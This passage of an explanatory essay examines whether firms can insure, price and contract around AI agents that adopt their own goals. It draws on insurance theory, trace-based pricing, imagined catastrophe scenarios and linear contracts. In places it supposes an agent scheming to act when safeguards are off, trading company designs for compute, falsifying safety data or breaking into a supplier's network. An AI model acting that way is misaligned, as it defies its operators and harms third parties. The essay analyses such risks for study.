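Suppose the agent has a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers, and the firm owns assets worth $30 million. If the damage happens, the victims recover at most $32 million from the firm and its insurer and bear at least $968 million themselves. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $30,000 because it can lose no more than its assets. The agent therefore looks profitable to the firm even though its expected cost to society is twice what it earns.

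*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the standard legal term "judgment-proof" for a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a firm has too little reason to be careful. A policy with a low limit does little to change that, because the insurer doesn't have to pay for damage above the limit either. Restricting the agent's permissions could cap the harm itself, as far as the restriction holds.

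### Is such an agent insurable?

In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed eight criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list them and apply a shortened version to current AI risks. An agent that sets its own goals has trouble with nearly all eight:

| Berliner's criterion | Difficulty with an agent that sets its own goals |
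|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | The agent may choose when and how a loss happens |
| Maximum possible loss | There is no ceiling unless something outside the agent imposes one |
| Average loss per event | Nobody can average over outcomes that nobody has described |
| Loss exposure (how often losses happen) | Past frequency may not carry over to a new goal |
| Information asymmetry | The firm may know more than the insurer, and the agent more than either |
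| Premium | A cautious premium may exceed what the agent earns |
| Cover limits | The insurer can set a limit, but somebody else then bears the large losses |
| Public policy | Insurers don't cover deliberate harm, and it is unclear whose intention counts |

If the battery agent leaks a design in pursuit of its own goal, it acts deliberately, but the leak is an accident from the firm's point of view. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that traditional policies don't adequately settle whether an exclusion applies to such harm. This last difficulty is probably the easiest to fix, because insurers could write clearer policies.

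Losses caused by an agent pursuing a goal are harder to treat as random than losses from fire, because the agent might wait until its safeguards are switched off. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a constant rate of incidents, unaffected by how long ago the last one happened, may be a good model of a scheming AI system, because such a system would avoid becoming predictable. That might be right about the timing, but the agent would also do best to act when the safeguards were weakest. An insurer that had estimated the rate while the safeguards were working would then have underestimated it.

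Leung and colleagues make independence one of their six criteria, though it isn't on Berliner's list under that name. In a pool of 1,000 firms like this one, independent losses would average $100,000 per policy and typically vary by about $31,000 from year to year. If all 1,000 agents instead ran on the same model and failed together once in a hundred years, the average would still be $100,000, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years and $10 billion in the other. At $320,000 per policy, it would collect $320 million in premiums that year. Selling more policies would not help, because each new one would bring another claim in the same year.

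This is a realistic worry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply more than 80 percent of the foundation models that businesses use. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other firms build their products. The potion game also suggested that copies of one model tend to choose similar goals. Leung and colleagues conclude that the failure of a major model provider violates three of their criteria, because the losses would be correlated, have no clear maximum, and require a premium that nobody would pay. They found no product that covers such losses across many customers.

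### Pricing from what the agent does

Insurers have few records of losses caused by AI agents, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Xu and colleagues use the agent's trace, a log of every action it takes. Their method works as follows:

1. Software sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money.
2. Fixed rules score the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent caused it. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that changes nothing carries no risk.
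3. The rules combine the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the loss the insurer would have to pay.

The third step matters because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. On 25,000 simulated tasks, a price based only on the product was off by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price was off by $569. With a single price for everyone, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. In a simulated market, these customers dropped their policies, which left the insurer with the riskier customers and pushed the price up further.

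The $569 figure is less impressive because the researchers' own rules also produced the losses that the price had to match. Experts who reviewed 300 of these loss estimates accepted 295, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On real coding tasks, the trace score ranked a riskier run above a safer one only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers present the results as a way to compare policies, not as final insurance rates.

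Accurate prices don't prevent losses, which may be the more useful finding. When the system also used the traces to stop or review risky actions in 1,000 real coding tasks, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases fell by 72 percent. It reviewed 18.8 percent of the tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers had to check 51.3 percent for the same protection.

Xu and colleagues exclude agents that create new goals, and their main theorem helps explain why. The number of past tasks an insurer needs grows in proportion to the number of features it has to track, such as the kinds of action the agent can take and the length of its tasks. It also grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss, so doubling that loss requires sixteen times as much data if nothing else changes. A defined role keeps both the number of features and the largest possible loss finite. When the battery agent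 starts trading electricity, it adds new kinds of action and perhaps a much larger maximum loss, so the insurer has to start collecting data again.

### Pricing from tests

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes to replace missing loss records with tests. Its formula is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Exposure measures how much the customer uses AI. The next two factors adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, and for its industry. The accumulation factor covers the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose the battery firm's expected loss is $100,000, good safeguards earn it a 10 percent discount, its sector carries no adjustment, and the insurer adds 50 percent for accumulation. With a profit margin of 10 percent, the premium is $100,000 × 0.9 × 1.5 ÷ 0.9 = $150,000.

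The probability would come from running the agent many times under realistic conditions and counting its failures. The severity would come partly from the cost of similar incidents without AI and partly from red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. These tests improve on tables of past losses because they measure the current version of the customer's own system. Testing the current version matters because the length of task that a coding agent can finish alone has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, it will grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

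The paper also claims that red teaming can establish the upper end of possible losses. That seems too strong. If testers get an agent to do $2 million of damage, they have shown that the worst case is at least $2 million. An agent with a goal that none of them considered might do much worse, so the tests don't give an insurer the upper limit it needs.

From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year while an index of use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. The paper warns that these data are noisy. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents became one-fifth as frequent but five times as costly, the expected loss would stay the same, but insurers would need more capital and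 have to charge more.

### What insurers have managed to price before

Insurers can sometimes price a risk reasonably well without past records. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from the premiums for American nuclear power plants that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A leading government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. By 1992, the insurers' estimate had proved closer to the actual accident record.

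Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers who covered businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

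Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they know about, even when the odds are very uncertain, and bad at pricing dangers they have never considered. This is plausible, but the nuclear case gives it only limited support. Everyone knew what a reactor was for and what a meltdown would involve, and the insurers' policies capped their losses, so they never had to price a whole catastrophe.

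An agent that sets its own goals falls between these cases. Insurers now know that an agent might adopt an unlisted goal, which is more than they knew about lockdowns, but they don't know what the goal would be or what it would cost. Trout argues that simply recognising a category of risk helps a great deal, since insurers can then exclude it, limit it or charge for it. Only charging for it requires an estimate.

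### Writing down disasters that haven't happened

Carpenter and colleagues describe a method, "dark speculation", that is meant to produce such estimates. One group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the events in it are and how much they would cost. An agency adds the results to what is known from real events, publishes the new total and commissions another story.

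The idea comes from an American government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks. One of its scenarios specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb explodes, the amount of radioactive material inside and the direction of the wind. Details like these let an underwriter count the buildings and workers affected. They can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague disaster may look much less likely once someone has to explain each step.

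For the battery firm, a first round might produce three stories:

| Imagined event | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent trades the firm's designs for computing time | 0.2% | $20 million | $40,000 |
| It buys materials on credit to control their price | 0.1% | $50 million | $50,000 |
| It alters safety data, and the firm has to recall its batteries | 0.05% | $200 million | $100,000 |

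Together these add $190,000 to the expected loss and reduce the surplus from $400,000 to $210,000. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst would underestimate the expected loss without the exercise. If the analyst would have noticed a share π of the imagined risk anyway, the estimate is too low by 1 − π times the expected cost of that risk. With π = 0.3, the firm's analyst would miss $133,000 a year.

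The calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, but no event has happened against which to check them. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which the firm cannot take for granted without a cap. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method cannot measure events nobody has imagined, and warn that people who have done the exercise may become overconfident about the remaining risk.

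The method also collects only stories about disasters. To estimate surplus, the firm would need a second group writing stories about unexpected successes, such as an agent that abandons batteries for something more valuable. Otherwise each round would make the agent look worse, even if good surprises were as common as bad ones.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public documents available in May 2026. They could identify a position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53 percent of these and excluded it in 20 percent. In the other 27 percent, an ordinary policy neither mentioned the threat nor ruled it out, so a court might have to decide whether it was covered.

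Several companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018 and pays when a model does worse than its seller promised. Armilla, which works with insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, began selling AI liability cover in 2025 and later raised its limit to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit of the customer's agent. AIUC claims in its public materials to cover 44 of the 55 threats.

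Other insurers have moved to exclude AI risks instead. In January 2026, Verisk introduced exclusions for generative AI that any American insurer using its standard forms can adopt. W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which Leung and colleagues count as ruling out 39 of the 55 threats.

The battery firm's $10 million loss would fit within the limits that Armilla and AIUC advertise. Whether either would pay if the agent had changed its own goal depends on the contract. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in its marketing or used a phrase broad enough to include it, such as "AI agent failure". They describe their figures as an upper limit on the cover that insurers claim to offer. No seller of AI cover in their survey has published a full record of its losses.

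A companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents found little connection between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven insurance products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model as the world changes, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Reported incidents are an imperfect guide, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. Still, the existence of a policy is weak evidence that anyone has measured the risk it covers.

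### Charging for harm that nobody will insure

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* regards AI catastrophes costing more than about $50 billion, including the loss of control over AI systems with goals of their own, as almost uninsurable. It expects private insurers to offer limited cover for smaller losses. Its lead author, Trout, works for AIUC, which stands to gain if this market grows, so the paper's doubts about insuring catastrophes are more persuasive than its optimism about insuring smaller losses.

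The paper's main model for covering larger losses is the American system for nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. A similar arrangement for AI would help victims get paid, but it would only determine who bears a loss, and the government's share would be unlimited if the harm were.

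Trout would require the few leading AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and would forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million. Ordinary cyber insurance costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the limit. Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Its members would have both the incentive and the expertise to check each other's safety. But a mutual of a few developers would spread the risk poorly, especially if their systems shared a weakness.

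The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making firms pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the idea, courts would raise punitive damages after a near miss to reflect the expected cost of the disaster that might have happened.

Suppose the battery agent breaks into a supplier's network and does $1 million of damage, and experts testify that there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would shut down a power grid at a cost of $20 billion. The firm would owe $21 million, which is the $1 million of damage plus the $20 million expected cost of the shutdown. With assets of $30 million, it could pay this but not $20 billion. The threat of such a bill would give a firm a reason to be careful even if it couldn't pay for the disaster itself.

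The court would still need to estimate the chance and the cost of the larger disaster. It would know more than an insurer did beforehand, because it could examine what the agent did and perhaps what it was trying to achieve. But the approach depends on near misses that people recognise. If an agent's first serious incident is the catastrophe itself, the charge comes too late. The approach also conflicts with insurance, because limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that scholars disagree about which approach would do more good.

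### Guaranteeing some of the benefit

The calculations so far treat the $500,000 benefit as certain, but an agent that picks its own projects might produce much less. Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers, who often have options their employer doesn't know about.

In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that an employer in this position can guarantee itself a minimum payoff with a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output. Suppose the firm hires a contractor to develop battery designs. The firm knows of one project that would produce $1 million on average and cost the contractor $100,000 in effort, and it offers the contractor half the output.

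The contractor could earn $500,000 − $100,000 = $400,000 from the known project, so it will choose a different one only if that pays at least as much. No project has a negative cost, so half of the chosen project's output must be worth at least $400,000 on average. The firm receives the other half, so it is guaranteed at least $400,000 on average too, even if the contractor picks a project the firm has never heard of.

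For a share α, known output *y* and known cost *c*, the guarantee is

(1 − α) × (*y* − *c*/α).

In this example the best share is about 32 percent, which guarantees the firm about $468,000. Carroll showed that no other kind of contract can guarantee more than the best linear one. For instance, a flat fee of $200,000 for any working design would guarantee nothing, because the contractor might find an effortless way to produce working designs that nobody wants to buy.

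Carroll's result bounds the firm's benefit without a list of the contractor's possible actions, but it assumes the firm knows what the contractor wants. The proof works because the contractor wants money, so the firm can infer from the contractor's choice that the project must pay well.

Suppose the firm instead gives the battery agent a score equal to half of the output, and the agent has come to value simulating ant colonies as much as a score of $400,000. It could produce nothing for the firm and be just as satisfied. If the firm knew that no outside interest was worth more than $100,000 to the agent, the guarantee would fall only to $300,000. To know that, the firm would need a limit on how strongly the agent could want something that nobody has listed.

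The proof also assumes that output is never negative. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning $2 million or losing $10 million. A contractor who takes half of any gain and bears none of the loss would earn $500,000 on average, and so would prefer it to the known project. The firm would lose $4.5 million on average.

The firm could make the contract with the company that supplies the agent, since that company does want money. The supplier would then have a reason to choose a productive agent and watch it closely. But the guarantee would hold only if the supplier could predict what its agent would do, and a new goal may surprise the supplier as much as it surprises the firm. The supplier would also have to share the losses, and its promise to do so would be worth only as much as it could afford to pay.
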